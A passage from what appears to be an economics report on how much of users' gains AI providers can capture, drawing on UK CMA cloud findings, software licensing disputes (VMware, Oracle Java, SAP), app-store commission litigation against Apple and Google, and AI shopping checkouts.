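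Both explanations are therefore partly right, but the evidence for better quality is stronger where switching is easy. Nagle and Yue's savings estimate is the best evidence for the other explanation, since even on OpenRouter, where switching takes little effort, users picked closed models that did worse on benchmarks than open ones. Habit could explain those choices, but so could distrust of Chinese developers or qualities that the benchmarks missed.

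A buyer can test which explanation applies to its own work by sending the same few hundred tasks to both kinds of model and having staff check and fix the results without knowing which model produced them. If the open model's results take no longer to fix, the buyer has been paying extra out of habit.

### What would weaken the limit

Closed providers would benefit most from a wider lead over open models on the most valuable tasks. Mozilla estimates that open models are about 4.4 months behind on the length of task they can complete in half of attempts. At the recent rate of progress, the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. If the closed model manages 12 hours of work, the open one manages about seven, and a provider can charge a premium only for tasks longer than that.

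In the earlier example of a temporary lead, the provider kept 27% of the available surplus over the year. If rivals took twice as long to catch up, the provider would be the only one able to diagnose faults for eight months and would face the weaker rival for the other four. Its share would rise to 40%. So far, the gap between open and closed models seems to be narrowing. Mozilla finds that the length of task open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed ones.

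Developers could also stop releasing their weights. Existing copies would keep working, but closed providers could charge for every later improvement. This risk is real because open developers earn little. According to Menlo, they and the companies that host their models together get only 4% of enterprise spending, and hosts that undercut a developer's prices don't contribute to its training costs.

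A few companies' decisions would matter a great deal, because Moonshot's Kimi models account for 61% of what American firms spend on open models and DeepSeek's for another 15%. A developer can earn more without entirely abandoning open releases by selling access itself for a few months before it publishes the weights. Mozilla's ranking already has a separate category for models with weights "promised, not shipped". However, Mozilla also reports that a major American lab returned to open releases in the summer.

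Legal restrictions could take effect faster. American firms spend 89% of their open-model budgets on Chinese models, so a US ban on those models would remove most of the alternatives they currently use. Meta's Llama, the most popular Western open model in Menlo's data, has 7%. Mozilla says that Washington debated a ban on open models and decided against it. But in June, a US export-control order took Claude Fable 5 off the market three days after its release, and it stayed unavailable until July. It would be harder to stop people from running weights they had already downloaded, but large companies and commercial hosts would almost certainly comply with a ban.

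When chips are scarce, open-weight models limit prices less, even if the models themselves don't change, because a host's price depends on what it pays for chips. In the market of 111 tasks, suppose the rival whose fault diagnosis is worth $300 is an open-weight model. When hosts charge $1 per task, the leader earns only $200, or 16% of the available surplus.

Suppose chip rents rise and hosts have to charge $3. If a long contract keeps the leader's rent at the old rate, it can charge $3 for each memo and review and $203 for the diagnosis. It earns $422, or 33% of the surplus, without improving its model. Part of that gain comes from its cheap contract and would disappear when the contract ended. Tunguz quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that cloud chips were sold out, so hosts may already face rising rents. A large buyer that runs an open model on its own chips is better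 protected because its costs don't rise with rents.

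## What cloud and enterprise software pricing shows

Cloud and software companies have sold to businesses for decades without knowing what each task is worth to the customer. Some have still earned very high profits, partly because switching to another provider would be expensive for their customers. AI providers already use many of the same types of contracts.

### Cloud profits and the cost of capital

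Cloud companies rent out computing power and storage. Most charge by the amount used, such as per hour of a processor or per gigabyte stored for a month. Like a token price, the rate is the same for a hobby website and a bank's payment system. Customers who get more value pay more only to the extent that their work needs more computing.

In July 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that competition in the cloud market wasn't working well. Its *Summary of final decision* (2025) puts British customers' cloud spending at £10.5 billion in 2024. Amazon's AWS and Microsoft each had 30–40% of the market for basic computing and storage across the UK and the European Economic Area, while Google had 5–10%. Less than 1% of customers switch provider in a year.

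The CMA's *Appendix E* compares the leaders' profits with their cost of capital, the return that investors need to fund the business. If competition works, high profits should attract new capacity until returns fall to about that level. The CMA put the cost of capital at 10–14% a year before tax, and AWS earned far more.

| Year | AWS return on capital | AWS operating margin | Google Cloud operating margin |
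|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 37% | 30% | −43% |
| 2021 | 37% | 30% | −12% |
| 2022 | 32% | 29% | −7% |
| 2023 | 28% | 27% | 5% |
| 2024 | 30% | 37% | 14% |
| January to March 2025 | – | 39% | 18% |

Google's 2020 figure is based on an older accounting rule that spread the cost of servers over fewer years. The returns in the table depend on how the CMA estimated AWS's liabilities, but even its most cautious measure gives 23–29%. Microsoft's exact returns are confidential, but the CMA says that returns on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, had been above 20% for three years.

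These figures allow a rough estimate of how much AWS earned beyond a normal return. Its operating profit in 2024 was $40 billion, which at a 30% return implies about $133 billion of capital. A normal return of 10–14% on that capital would have been $13–19 billion. AWS therefore earned $21–27 billion more than a normal return, or 20–25% of its revenue.

More competition wouldn't necessarily have cut prices by that much, because some of the excess may be a reward for running data centres well or investing early. The CMA says, only as an illustration, that UK customers would pay about £500 million a year extra if prices were 5% too high.

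High returns are good evidence of market power, but the capture share also depends on how much customers gain. If AWS's customers gain $1, net of what they pay, for each dollar they spend, its 37% operating margin implies a capture share of about 27%. If they gain $5, the share is 7%. The true figures would be somewhat higher, since an operating margin also subtracts costs that don't vary with use.

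The table also shows that AWS's margin rose by ten percentage points in 2024, but its return on capital rose by only two, because it was using more capital for each dollar of revenue. AI providers that own their data centres could show the same pattern, so tracking their margins alone could be misleading.

Growth probably helped to keep cloud prices down. UK spending has grown by nearly 30% a year since 2020, so almost a quarter of each year's spending was new. A provider that exploited its existing customers risked losing their future work to a competitor. Many large customers already used another provider that could take this work. According to the CMA's *Appendix I*, only 7.5% of customers used more than one cloud in 2023, but they accounted for 40.8% of spending.

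### The price of moving data out

Cloud providers generally let customers bring data in for free and charge them egress fees to take it out. The CMA's *Appendix Q* gives AWS's list price for large volumes leaving its London data centres as 5 cents per gigabyte, compared with 2 cents for moving data between AWS regions. The CMA concluded that AWS's egress prices were well above its costs.

AWS replied that the fees pay for a fast and secure network. Google said that sending data out of its network requires extra equipment at the edge. But much of the same equipment also brings data in, which customers get for free, and many networks exchange traffic without charging each other. Cost alone therefore doesn't explain why customers pay to move data out but not in.

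Suppose a company stores a petabyte (a million gigabytes) at AWS. At 2.3 cents per gigabyte, storage costs $23,000 a month. Moving all the data out at 5 cents per gigabyte costs $50,000, or about two months' storage, which wouldn't stop many companies from switching to a much cheaper rival. But if the company kept its data at AWS and used software on another cloud that read all of it once a month, it would pay that $50,000 every month, more than twice its storage bill. On these numbers, the fee does more to discourage companies from using two clouds together than from moving completely.

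The technical work of moving is often a bigger obstacle. Each cloud has its own features and interfaces, so engineers may have to rewrite programs and learn new tools. The CMA found that many customers think switching is not worthwhile.

We may soon learn how much the fees mattered. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) reports that AWS and Microsoft are dropping them for UK customers who switch, and lowering them for customers who use several clouds. The EU's Data Act also covers switching charges. If fewer than 1% of UK customers still switch each year after the fees change, the technical obstacles probably mattered more.

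### Discounts for large customers

Large cloud customers often negotiate committed-spend discounts, the kind of contract that the theory of menu pricing recommends for AI. The CMA's *Appendix B* says these negotiated discounts go mainly to larger customers, while published discounts are open to everyone.

A discount can make it hard for a rival to win part of a customer's work. Suppose a company buys $10 million of computing a year at list prices and gets 10% off for committing to that amount, so it pays $9 million. A rival wants to take over $2 million of the work. If the company would then lose its whole discount, it would pay its first provider $8 million for the rest. Moving the work would save it only $1 million, so the rival would have to charge less than that for work with a list price of $2 million.

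If the discount fell only to 8%, the company would owe $7.36 million, and the rival could charge up to $1.64 million. The discount's terms therefore matter much more than its headline size. The CMA found that rivals could compete profitably against the agreements in their current form, and concluded that the agreements didn't harm competition. It might reach a different conclusion about an AI contract that took away the whole discount when a customer tried a second provider.

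Negotiation also lets providers charge customers different prices based on how likely they are to leave, without estimating what the computing is worth to them. The communications regulator Ofcom warned in its 2023 *Cloud services market study final report*, which led to the CMA's investigation, that customers who can't credibly threaten to leave may pay more. A company that already runs some of its work on a second cloud can easily make that threat, so it may get a lower price than a small firm that can't, even if it gets more value from the service.

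### How prices can fall while some customers pay more

Cloud prices have fallen sharply. Amazon launched its storage service in 2006 at 15 cents per gigabyte per month, and by the end of 2016 it charged 2.3 cents.

More recent price changes are mixed. The CMA's *Appendix F* covers prices for Microsoft's five largest cloud services from 2018 to 2022, adjusted for inflation and discounts. Most products got cheaper, but 30–50% of the products in each service got more expensive, and 5–10% of all products at least doubled in price. Average list prices fell by 30–60% in four of Google's five largest cloud services from 2020 to 2023.

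The CMA gave these results little weight because it didn't have matching data on costs. If a product's price falls from 10 cents to 7 cents while its cost falls from 8 cents to 4, the customer saves 3 cents, but the seller's margin rises from 20% to 43%.

A customer can also pay more in dollars while the list price falls. Suppose a new customer negotiates 30% off a service with a list price of $100 and pays $70. Three years later, the list price is $90. The customer has built its systems around the service, so the provider offers only 10% off at renewal. The customer now pays $81, 16% more than before. A new customer with an offer from a rival might still get 30% off and pay $63.

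Averages can hide this because new customers' savings offset old customers' losses. To detect it, an investigator would need several years of invoices from the same customers, including discounts. The same applies to AI. When Anthropic and OpenAI cut their list prices by a fifth in November, a customer whose discount had just ended could have received a higher bill.

### Microsoft's licences on rival clouds

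Microsoft competes with AWS and Google in the cloud, but it also sells software that many of their customers need, such as the Windows Server operating system. The CMA found that AWS and Google sometimes pay Microsoft more for this software at wholesale than some of Microsoft's own cloud customers pay at retail.

The CMA's *Appendix T* estimates what Windows Server would have cost Microsoft in 2024 at the rates AWS pays. For every $100 that customers spent on Windows machines on Azure, the licences would have cost $50 to $80. If AWS matched Azure's price, it would have $20 to $50 left to cover the machines, the electricity and its profit.

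The licences make up only 5–20% of what those customers spent on Azure. AWS's disadvantage is therefore small when it competes for all of a customer's work and large when it competes only for the Windows machines. The CMA thinks most customers fall between these two cases.

Many companies also own Windows Server licences from when they ran their own data centres. If they meet Microsoft's conditions, they can use these on Azure at no extra charge, but they can't take them to AWS or Google. Since 30 September 2025, customers have also been unable to buy Microsoft licences from independent service providers that run their services on AWS, Google Cloud or Alibaba. CFSL, a group that campaigns against such licensing, objects to this further limit.

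Responding to the provisional findings, Microsoft (2025) argued that rivals can compete profitably and that the CMA hadn't shown harm to customers. After the final decision, Microsoft said that the cloud market "has never been so dynamic and competitive", according to National Technology's *CMA finds Amazon and Microsoft harming competition in UK cloud market*. But the CMA found that AWS and Google pass on to their customers at least some of what they pay for Microsoft's software, and that these customers generally see them as more expensive than Microsoft.

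The dispute now extends to AI. On 16 October, the CMA proposed giving Microsoft's business software "strategic market status", which would let the regulator set rules for the company. *UK regulator proposes new oversight of Microsoft business software* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the proposal covers products used by more than a million UK businesses and public bodies, and that the rules could address bundles and compatibility. The final decision is due by 13 February 2027 (CMA, *Proposed decision*, 2026).

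Microsoft's licence prices depend on where the software runs, and Microsoft doesn't need to know what the customer uses the software for. A company that sells both office software and an AI assistant could do something similar by charging for rival assistants' access to documents that its own assistant reads for free.

### Charging by what the seller can count

Makers of business software usually can't see how much money their product makes or saves a customer, so they charge by something they can count that tends to rise with that amount.

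| Charging unit | Why it may follow value | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Processor cores | Bigger jobs need more computing | Idle cores cost as much as busy ones |
| Named users | More staff benefit from the software | The bill falls if automation replaces staff |
| Total employees | Larger companies can usually pay more | The customer pays for people who never use the product |
| Company revenue | The software supports more business | A retailer with thin margins pays as much as a profitable bank |
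| Indirect access | Other programs also depend on the software | The bill can rise when the customer connects a new program |

All of these units follow value only roughly. When a seller switches units, some customers' bills can multiply even though the software and their use of it stay the same. Three such changes show how much the outcome depends on the customer's alternatives.

**Broadcom and VMware.** VMware's software lets one physical server do the work of many, and large companies had built their data centres around it. Broadcom, a chip and software company, bought VMware in November 2023. The next month it stopped selling permanent licences and moved customers to subscriptions. It merged many products into a few bundles and cut the list price of the largest from $700 to $350 per core per year. Customers had to pay for at least 16 cores per processor.

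Many bills rose steeply anyway. Suppose a company had bought permanent licences for 64 cores and was paying $60 per core for support, or $3,840 a year. The large bundle would cost it $22,400, almost six times as much, even if it used only the parts it already had. Smaller bundles were cheaper, but a company that needed one feature from the large bundle had to buy all of it.

The telephone company AT&T sued Broadcom in 2024 over support for its existing licences, and said Broadcom had proposed a price increase of 1,050%. The companies settled later that year without disclosing the terms.

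Few of the largest customers seem to have left quickly. In September 2025, Broadcom said that more than 90% of its 10,000 largest VMware customers had bought the large bundle. The research firm Gartner still expected about 35% of VMware workloads to move elsewhere by 2028. Both can be right, because moving thousands of virtual machines takes years, and a company may sign a new contract to give itself time to move. Meanwhile, the operating margin of Broadcom's software division rose from 67% to 77% in a year.

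**Oracle and Java.** Many companies run programs written in Java, and Oracle sells a version of the software needed to run them. Until January 2023, its list prices started at $2.50 a month per desktop user and $25 a month per processor. Oracle then began charging new subscribers for every employee, from $15 a month each for small companies down to $5.25 for the largest size with a published price. The count includes part-time staff and many contractors, whether or not they use Java.

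A company with 5,000 employees that used Java on 900 desktops and 50 processors would have paid $42,000 a year under the old prices. At the new rate of $10.50 per employee a month, it would pay $630,000 a year, 15 times as much. The increase would be much smaller for a company that used Java on every employee's desktop, and Gartner estimated that most companies would pay two to five times as much as before.

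Of the three cases, Oracle's per-employee price for Java was the least closely tied to the value customers received and the easiest to avoid. Amazon, Microsoft and others offer free versions of Java that run most of the same programs. New Relic, which monitors software for its customers, found that Oracle's share of the Java versions in use fell from 75% in 2020 to 34% in 2022 and 21% in 2024. Most of that fall came after Oracle started charging for more commercial uses in 2019 but before it introduced the per-employee price. The figures also count installations, many of which were free, so they don't show how many paying customers left.

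Oracle can still earn a lot from companies that don't know where Java runs in their systems. If an audit finds a few unlicensed copies, Oracle can ask for a subscription that covers the entire workforce. A company that keeps a good inventory can replace those copies before an audit.

**SAP and indirect access.** SAP's software records a company's orders, stock and accounts. Customers mostly paid for each named user. But people can reach those records through another program, for instance by placing an order in an app that passes it to SAP's software. SAP argued that these people needed licences too.

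The drinks company Diageo paid SAP between £50 million and £61 million over about eleven years. SAP then claimed another £54.5 million because Diageo's sales staff and customers used two new systems that exchanged data with its software. In February 2017, the High Court in London ruled that Diageo owed additional fees but did not yet decide how much. SAP also claimed more than $600 million from the brewer AB InBev, which settled the same year.

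After customers complained, SAP introduced a different charge in 2018, based on the number of documents, such as orders and invoices, that other programs create in its system. This follows value better than counting everyone who might place an order, but a €5 order line still counts the same as a €5 million one. SAP later offered discounts of up to 90% to persuade customers to switch.

There is no public sign that many customers left SAP over indirect access. Replacing the system that runs a company's orders and accounts can take years. Most customers negotiated, complained through user groups or limited what they connected. Their complaints changed how SAP charged, but the threat of leaving probably had little effect.

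### Discrimination without inferring task value

None of these sellers had to work out what a task was worth. Broadcom could raise prices because leaving VMware takes years. An AI provider could raise prices at renewal in the same way.

Suppose the factory in the market of 111 tasks pays $60 for each monthly fault diagnosis under an annual contract and has no other way to get the work done. The provider doubles the price at every renewal and watches whether the factory stays, without reading any prompts. After three renewals, the price is $480, close to the full $500 that the diagnosis is worth. If the price of contract reviews stays at $60, the provider earns $1,069 a month, or 83% of the available surplus, compared with 50% at a single price.

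The method works only if the factory has no alternative. If the rival from the earlier example, worth $300 to the factory, is available for $2, the factory will pay the provider at most $202. It will leave at the second renewal, when the price reaches $240. Even without a rival, a fourth doubling would drive the factory away, so a careful seller would use smaller increases as the price rose.

Audits matter more when AI is sold by the seat than by the token, because a provider that charges by the token already measures all use. If one employee's account runs an agent that does work for 50 colleagues, a provider that charges by the seat could argue that the company owes it for 51 seats. The same agent might also read and write records in software from SAP or another company, and trigger a charge for indirect access. Software companies that control those records could then take some of the gains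 from AI even if the model itself is cheap.

### How hard it is to leave an AI provider

AI is easier to leave than most of these products because models take text and return text, and many providers use similar programming interfaces. Routing services also let customers choose from many models through one connection. Vercel's customers already switch often.

Text is also very cheap to move. A billion tokens take up roughly four gigabytes, so moving them out of a cloud at 5 cents per gigabyte costs about 20 cents. Having a new model read them costs $8,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's standard input price, or $4,000 if the customer can wait for batch processing. That is still a small sum for a company with a billion tokens of useful records.

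Even a small amount of stored context can be hard to move to another provider. A company can export its documents, but it may not be able to export everything the provider's system has saved about how the company's staff work. A new model may also interpret the same notes differently.

The largest cost of switching AI providers is likely to come from agents built into a company's work. Each agent may have access to several internal systems, and staff will have adjusted its instructions to suit one model. Suppose a company has 40 agents, and an engineer needs two weeks at $3,000 a week to adapt and test each one on a different model. Switching would cost $240,000. If the company spends $1 million a year on AI and expects to stay with the new provider for two years, its current provider can charge about 12% more than an equally good rival.

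AI could reduce that cost. The CMA expects coding agents to cut some of the engineering effort needed to switch clouds, and these agents should be able to help customers move between models too. If they cut the work by three-quarters, the premium in the example would fall to 3%. Testing may be harder to speed up than the rewriting, particularly for agents that handle payments or medical records.

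Cloud contracts can also make it harder for customers to leave an AI provider if they buy its models through a cloud company's marketplace. Suppose a company is going to fall $500,000 short of the amount it promised to spend with AWS this year, and its contract counts AI purchases towards that amount. It has to pay the $500,000 anyway, so buying $500,000 of Claude through AWS costs it nothing extra. A rival model that AWS doesn't sell would cost this company more, even at $200,000.

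In 2025, the CMA found that AI still played a limited role in customers' choice of cloud, though it expected that role to grow. AI providers are also still competing for a lot of new business, as the leading cloud providers were while cloud spending grew by nearly 30% a year. Broadcom raised prices after buying a mature product that customers had already built their systems around. AI providers may be in a similar position once most companies have chosen their models and the providers' sales teams start to earn more from renewals than from new customers.

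## What app-store commissions show

Software makers charge by the number of cores or employees because they can't see how much their product earns for the customer, but app-store owners can see sales. Apple takes a percentage of what people pay for many iPhone apps, so its fee rises with the price, even though a $500 app costs Apple about as much to deliver as a $3 one.

Suppose independent sellers offered the 111 tasks through an app store that took 30% of each sale, and each seller charged the full amount its task was worth. The store would get 90 cents from each memo, $18 from each contract review and $150 from the fault diagnosis. The total would be $420, or 33% of the available surplus. The store wouldn't need to know what any task was worth, because the sellers would have worked that out when setting prices.

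But the commission depends on the price, not directly on the value. If a rival forced the seller of the diagnosis to cut its price to $202, the store would get about $61 instead of $150, even if the diagnosis was still worth $500 to the factory.

### Apple's and Google's rates

Apple has charged a headline commission of 30% since it opened the App Store in 2008. The most detailed public account of how the commission works is the UK Competition Appeal Tribunal's judgment in *Dr. Rachael Kent v Apple Inc. and Apple Distribution International Ltd* (2025), which decided a claim brought on behalf of about 36 million users of Apple devices.

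| Purchase | Apple's commission |
|---|---|
| Most paid apps, and digital goods sold inside apps | 30% |
| Subscriptions after the first year | 15% |
| Sales by developers earning up to $1 million a year | 15% |
| Subscriptions in some video and news apps | 15% |
| Books, music and video bought on the seller's website | 0% |
| Taxi rides, food deliveries and other physical goods and services | 0% |

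An expert for the claimant estimated the average commission rate at 25.2%. Apple says most developers pay 15%, according to MacRumors' *Apple Appeals $1.8 Billion UK Antitrust Ruling Over App Store Fees* (2025). Both figures can be true because a small number of large developers pay most of the commission.

Apple charges no commission on most sales made through apps. It put developers' total sales in 2022 at $1.1 trillion, but could charge commission only on digital goods and services, which made up $104 billion, or less than a tenth. Phil Schiller, a senior Apple executive, told the Tribunal that Apple can't tell whether physical goods ever arrive. Thin margins may be another reason, since a taxi company that keeps a fifth of each fare couldn't pay a 30% commission on it.

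Google's Play Store has also had a headline commission rate of 30%, and since 2021 it has charged 15% on a developer's first $1 million a year. Android users can install apps from other stores, but few do, and the CMA found that those stores put little pressure on Google's commission.

Both companies also made developers use the store's own payment system for most digital purchases and stopped them from pointing users to cheaper ways to pay. Without these "anti-steering" rules, a game developer could have offered a $10 item for $8 on its website. With a 3% card-processing fee, the developer would have kept $7.76 instead of $7, and the player would have saved $2.

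### What rate the Tribunal thought competitive

Apple didn't base its 30% commission on its costs. Schiller said that he and his colleagues looked at what other marketplaces charged, including the games store Steam, and that he knew of no financial analysis behind the rate. In 2011 he asked colleagues whether Apple might lower the rate to 25% or 20% once the store was making $1 billion a year in profit. Apple has kept the headline rate at 30%.

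The claimant's accountant estimated that the App Store's operating margin was about 75% in each financial year from 2016 to 2019, twice the 37% that AWS earned in 2024. Even with a commission of 10%, the margin in those years would have been 28–36%. Apple objected that its accounts don't separate the store's costs from those of the rest of the company, and that the estimate left out the value of Apple's brand and technology. The Tribunal accepted the estimate as reasonably reliable, partly because Apple's internal calculations gave similar results.

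Apple also argued that developers got good value for the commission. The Tribunal agreed that value to the buyer matters, but didn't accept that this explained such high profits. Developers might pay 30% only because they had no other way to reach iPhone users, so their payments couldn't show that the price was fair. The Tribunal called the opposite view the "willingness-to-pay fallacy". By the same reasoning, a monopolist couldn't justify charging $500 for the fault diagnosis by pointing out that the factory had paid it.

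The Tribunal estimated what Apple would have charged under competition by looking at stores for PC games and software. Steam had cut its rate from 30% to 20% for its largest developers, while Epic and Microsoft charged 12%. The Tribunal allowed for Apple's stronger brand and settled on 15–20% for distributing apps, then used the midpoint, 17.5%. For payments inside apps, it mainly compared Apple with Paddle, a payments company that charges 10% at most and 6–7% on average. The table applies the results to a £10 purchase on which Apple charges its full rate.

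| Service | Competitive rate | Overcharge at 30% | Part passed on to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling the app | 17.5% | £1.25 | £0.63 |
| Taking payments inside the app | 10% | £2.00 | £1.00 |

The Tribunal described some of this as "informed guesswork", and the PC stores aren't perfect comparisons. But the commission would have been too high even compared with the top of the Tribunal's range.

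### Who paid the overcharge

The last column of the table depends on how developers set prices. A developer who sells at price *p*, pays a commission rate *t* and has a cost of *c* per sale earns

(1 − *t*) × *p* − *c* = (1 − *t*) × (*p* − *c* ÷ (1 − *t*))

so the commission affects the best price in the same way as a rise in cost from *c* to *c* ÷ (1 − *t*). A music service that pays £6 in royalties per subscriber should price as if each one cost it £8.57 at a 30% commission, or £6.67 at 10%. For a game that costs nothing to supply to one more player, *c* is zero and the commission doesn't change the best price. The price that brings in the most revenue is the same whether the developer keeps 70% of it or 90%.

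The Tribunal expected developers with significant costs per sale to pass on 90% or more of an increase in commission, and thought those without such costs might pass on little or nothing. It had patchy evidence on how many developers were in each group, so it applied a 50% pass-on rate to all developers.

Hausfeld, the claimant's law firm, put users' losses at about £1.5 billion in *The UK Competition Appeal Tribunal has unanimously ruled* (2025). That is roughly £42 per user over nine years. According to ARY News' *Apple refused permission to appeal UK ruling on app store commissions*, the claimant's lawyers later calculated losses of £1.2 billion, including interest, for a slightly shorter period.

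Nobody has received any of this money yet. In July 2026 the Competition Appeal Tribunal ordered Apple to pay damages plus simple interest at 8% a year, but it hadn't set the amount, and Apple doesn't normally have to pay until the appeals are over. After the Tribunal refused it permission to appeal, Apple applied to the Court of Appeal. Zekaria (2026), in *Apple allowed UK appeal bid to challenge court loss*, reports that the hearing is due between the end of November 2026 and late March 2027. The court will consider permission to appeal and, if it grants permission, the appeal itself.

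If users paid half of the overcharge, developers paid the rest. Developers have also brought their own claims. Google agreed to pay UK developers £260 million, and the Tribunal approved the settlement in September (Law360's *Google Wins Approval For £260M Deal To End App-Fee Claim*). In June, Apple failed to stop a £785 million claim by developers.

### What happened when the rules changed

In 2021, in a case brought by Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, a US court ordered Apple to let developers direct users to other ways to pay. When the order took effect in January 2024, Apple allowed links to outside websites but charged developers 27% on purchases made through them. Developers also had to pay for card processing, so they kept about as much of a $10 purchase as before.

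| How the user pays $10 | Apple's fee | Card processing at 3% | Developer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the app | $3.00 | Included | $7.00 |
| Through a link, under Apple's 2024 terms | $2.70 | $0.30 | $7.00 |
| Through a link, after the contempt ruling | $0 | $0.30 | $9.70 |

In April 2025 the judge held Apple in contempt and banned it from charging any commission on linked purchases. Spotify and Amazon's Kindle app soon added links. Epic brought Fortnite back to the US App Store and offered players 20% back in store credit if they paid Epic directly, so at least some of the saving reached users.

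Even without a fee, links don't suit every developer. A developer who kept the same price would earn less through the link than from an in-app purchase if more than about 28% of buyers gave up when they had to leave the app.

The final rate is still unsettled. In December 2025 an appeals court upheld the contempt finding but ruled that Apple should be able to charge something. The Supreme Court then agreed to review the contempt finding (Constantin, *Supreme Court will hear Apple's appeal over App Store contempt finding*, 2026). It limited its review to one legal question (iClarified, *Supreme Court to Hear Apple's Appeal of App Store Contempt Ruling*, 2026), so its decision may not settle how much Apple can charge.

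Google's rates have changed too. In November 2025, Google proposed a settlement with Epic that would cap its fees at 9% or 20%, depending on the purchase.

The European Union's Digital Markets Act, which sets rules for the largest digital platforms, required Apple to allow other app stores and payment systems from March 2024. Apple let EU developers keep its old terms or switch to new ones, which lowered the commission to 17% or less but added 3% for using Apple's payment system and €0.50 a year for each installation beyond the first million.

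Suppose an app has 10 million installations and earns €1 million a year from the few users who pay. Under the old terms, its developer would owe Apple €300,000. Under the new ones, it would owe up to €170,000 in commission plus €4.5 million for installations. Developers of popular free apps therefore had good reason to stay on the old terms.

In April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million for restricting how developers could steer customers to cheaper offers. Apple is challenging the fine. In June it announced another set of fees for EU developers who use outside links: 2% for acquiring a new customer, 5–13% for store services and 5% for its technology. Together they come to at most 20%, down from 30%, but the developer still has to pay for card processing.

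Lower commissions in the EU don't seem to have lowered app prices much. A study by the consultancy Analysis Group found that developers who moved to the lower rates kept about nine in ten prices the same or raised them. The study covered only a few months, and Apple, which paid for it, has an obvious interest in the result. But the result fits the theory, since many apps cost almost nothing to supply to one more user. The Tribunal also found some evidence, though not strong, that small UK developers didn't always cut prices when Apple halved their commission in 2021.

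If a regulator caps a commission, most of the benefit may go to sellers at first. Users can gain later if the higher earnings lead to more or better apps. They gain sooner if sellers can offer discounts for paying another way, because sellers then have to share the saving to persuade users to switch.

### Commissions on purchases made through an assistant

Apple can charge a commission because it controls access to iPhone users and sees what they pay. AI providers usually pay such commissions rather than collect them. Under the standard terms, when a user buys a $20-a-month AI subscription inside an iPhone app, Apple takes $6 a month for the first year and $3 a month after that.

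Most AI tasks produce no sale that a provider could take a percentage of. A contract review may save a firm from an expensive mistake, but no payment passes through the provider. The same problem would make it hard to collect royalties on customers' discoveries. Shopping is an exception, because when someone uses ChatGPT to buy shoes, there is a sale, and OpenAI can see the price if the payment goes through its own checkout.

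OpenAI launched such a checkout, Instant Checkout, in September 2025 and charged merchants a fee. Press reports in January 2026 put the fee at 4% of each sale for merchants using Shopify, which makes software for online shops. OpenAI removed the feature on 4 March, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*.

Accounts differ on why it failed. The Keyword quotes OpenAI as saying that the first version wasn't flexible enough and that merchants would use their own checkouts instead. Fortune (2026) reports that it was prone to errors and that, because of the fee, few merchants adopted it.

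Walmart's experience suggests that lost sales were a bigger problem than the fee. It offered about 200,000 products through Instant Checkout, but shoppers were roughly a third as likely to buy there as when they clicked through to its own website (Albu, 2026, *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms*). If 3 in 100 shoppers on the website buy a $50 item that earns Walmart $5, but only 1 in 100 buys it in the chat, Walmart makes $15 from the website shoppers and $5 from the chat shoppers. A 4% fee would cost it another $2, a fifth of the $10 in profit it loses from fewer sales. Walmart has since put its own assistant, Sparky, inside ChatGPT, and customers pay through Walmart's system.

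OpenAI tried again on 13 November with ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its agents pay by card once the user has approved the purchase. For now, it is available only to Pro subscribers in the US, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI isn't taking a cut of purchases at this stage. That is weak evidence of what it will charge later, since Steve Jobs said when he announced the App Store in 2008 that Apple didn't intend to make money from it.

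Merchants can refuse an AI provider's terms much more easily than app developers can refuse Apple's, because customers can still buy directly from a merchant's website. Amazon stops AI agents from buying on its site, and United Airlines said in November that it would block them from booking tickets.

How much commission a merchant would pay depends on how many of the assistant's customers would otherwise have ordered directly. Suppose a retailer makes $10 on each $100 order, or $1,000 on 100 orders. If 80% of the people who order through an assistant would otherwise have ordered directly, the retailer would still make $800 without the assistant, so it won't accept a commission above 2%. If only 30% would have ordered directly, it will accept up to 7%. OpenAI expects users eventually to let their agents handle purchases entirely, within limits the users set. If that happens, fewer people will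 visit merchants' own sites, and OpenAI will be able to charge more.

For now, OpenAI earns money from merchants through advertising. Shopify merchants have been able to advertise inside ChatGPT in the US since September (Nichols, *Shopify becomes OpenAI's first e-commerce partner with ChatGPT Ads integration*, 2026). OpenAI's newer business tools also focus on helping users find companies and products (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Business Push to Discovery After Discontinuing Checkout Initiative*, 2026).

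Advertising could take more of a merchant's profit than a 4% commission. Suppose two retailers bid for the same ad spot, and a $100 order is worth $10 to one and $9 to the other. The first retailer has to pay about $9 per sale to win, while a 4% commission would cost it $4. The provider also learns from the bids what the customer is worth to each retailer, so it doesn't have to estimate that from the conversation.

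Retailers would pass some of a commission on to shoppers, and probably most of it, because they pay for every item they sell. The Tribunal expected the same of developers with similar costs. A retailer that charges the same price everywhere would spread the cost over all its customers. If it paid a 4% commission on a tenth of its sales, its prices might rise by up to about 0.4%, including for people who never use an AI assistant. Any measure of what AI providers capture would therefore have to include merchants' fees and advertising as well as what users pay.

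## Which regulatory tools address which problem

A provider can keep most of its users' gains if it knows roughly what their tasks are worth, has few close rivals, or has customers who would find it expensive to leave. Each of these calls for a different law, and a law aimed at the wrong one may achieve nothing. For example, a ban on using personal data wouldn't have lowered anyone's bill when Broadcom raised VMware's prices, because Broadcom didn't need that data to raise them.

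Most of the new laws target sellers that use personal data to set individual prices. No AI provider is publicly known to do this, so for now competition law and rules on switching providers are probably more useful.

### Laws on personalised prices

Americans often call this practice "surveillance pricing". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law and some US competition law, began a first study of it in July 2024. In January 2025, FTC staff reported that companies supplying pricing tools could use a wide range of data, including both information collected directly from people and inferences about them. The FTC (2025) presented these as initial findings from an unfinished study, and two of the five commissioners voted against letting staff release them.

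A second study began on 28 October 2026, when the FTC (2026) ordered nine companies to explain how they set prices and workers' pay. *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* (James, 2026) names three airlines, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart, Target and Walmart, none of which is an AI provider. The companies have 45 days to respond, so their answers should arrive around mid-December. The FTC can send such an order without suspecting a company of breaking the law, and it can ask a court to enforce the order.

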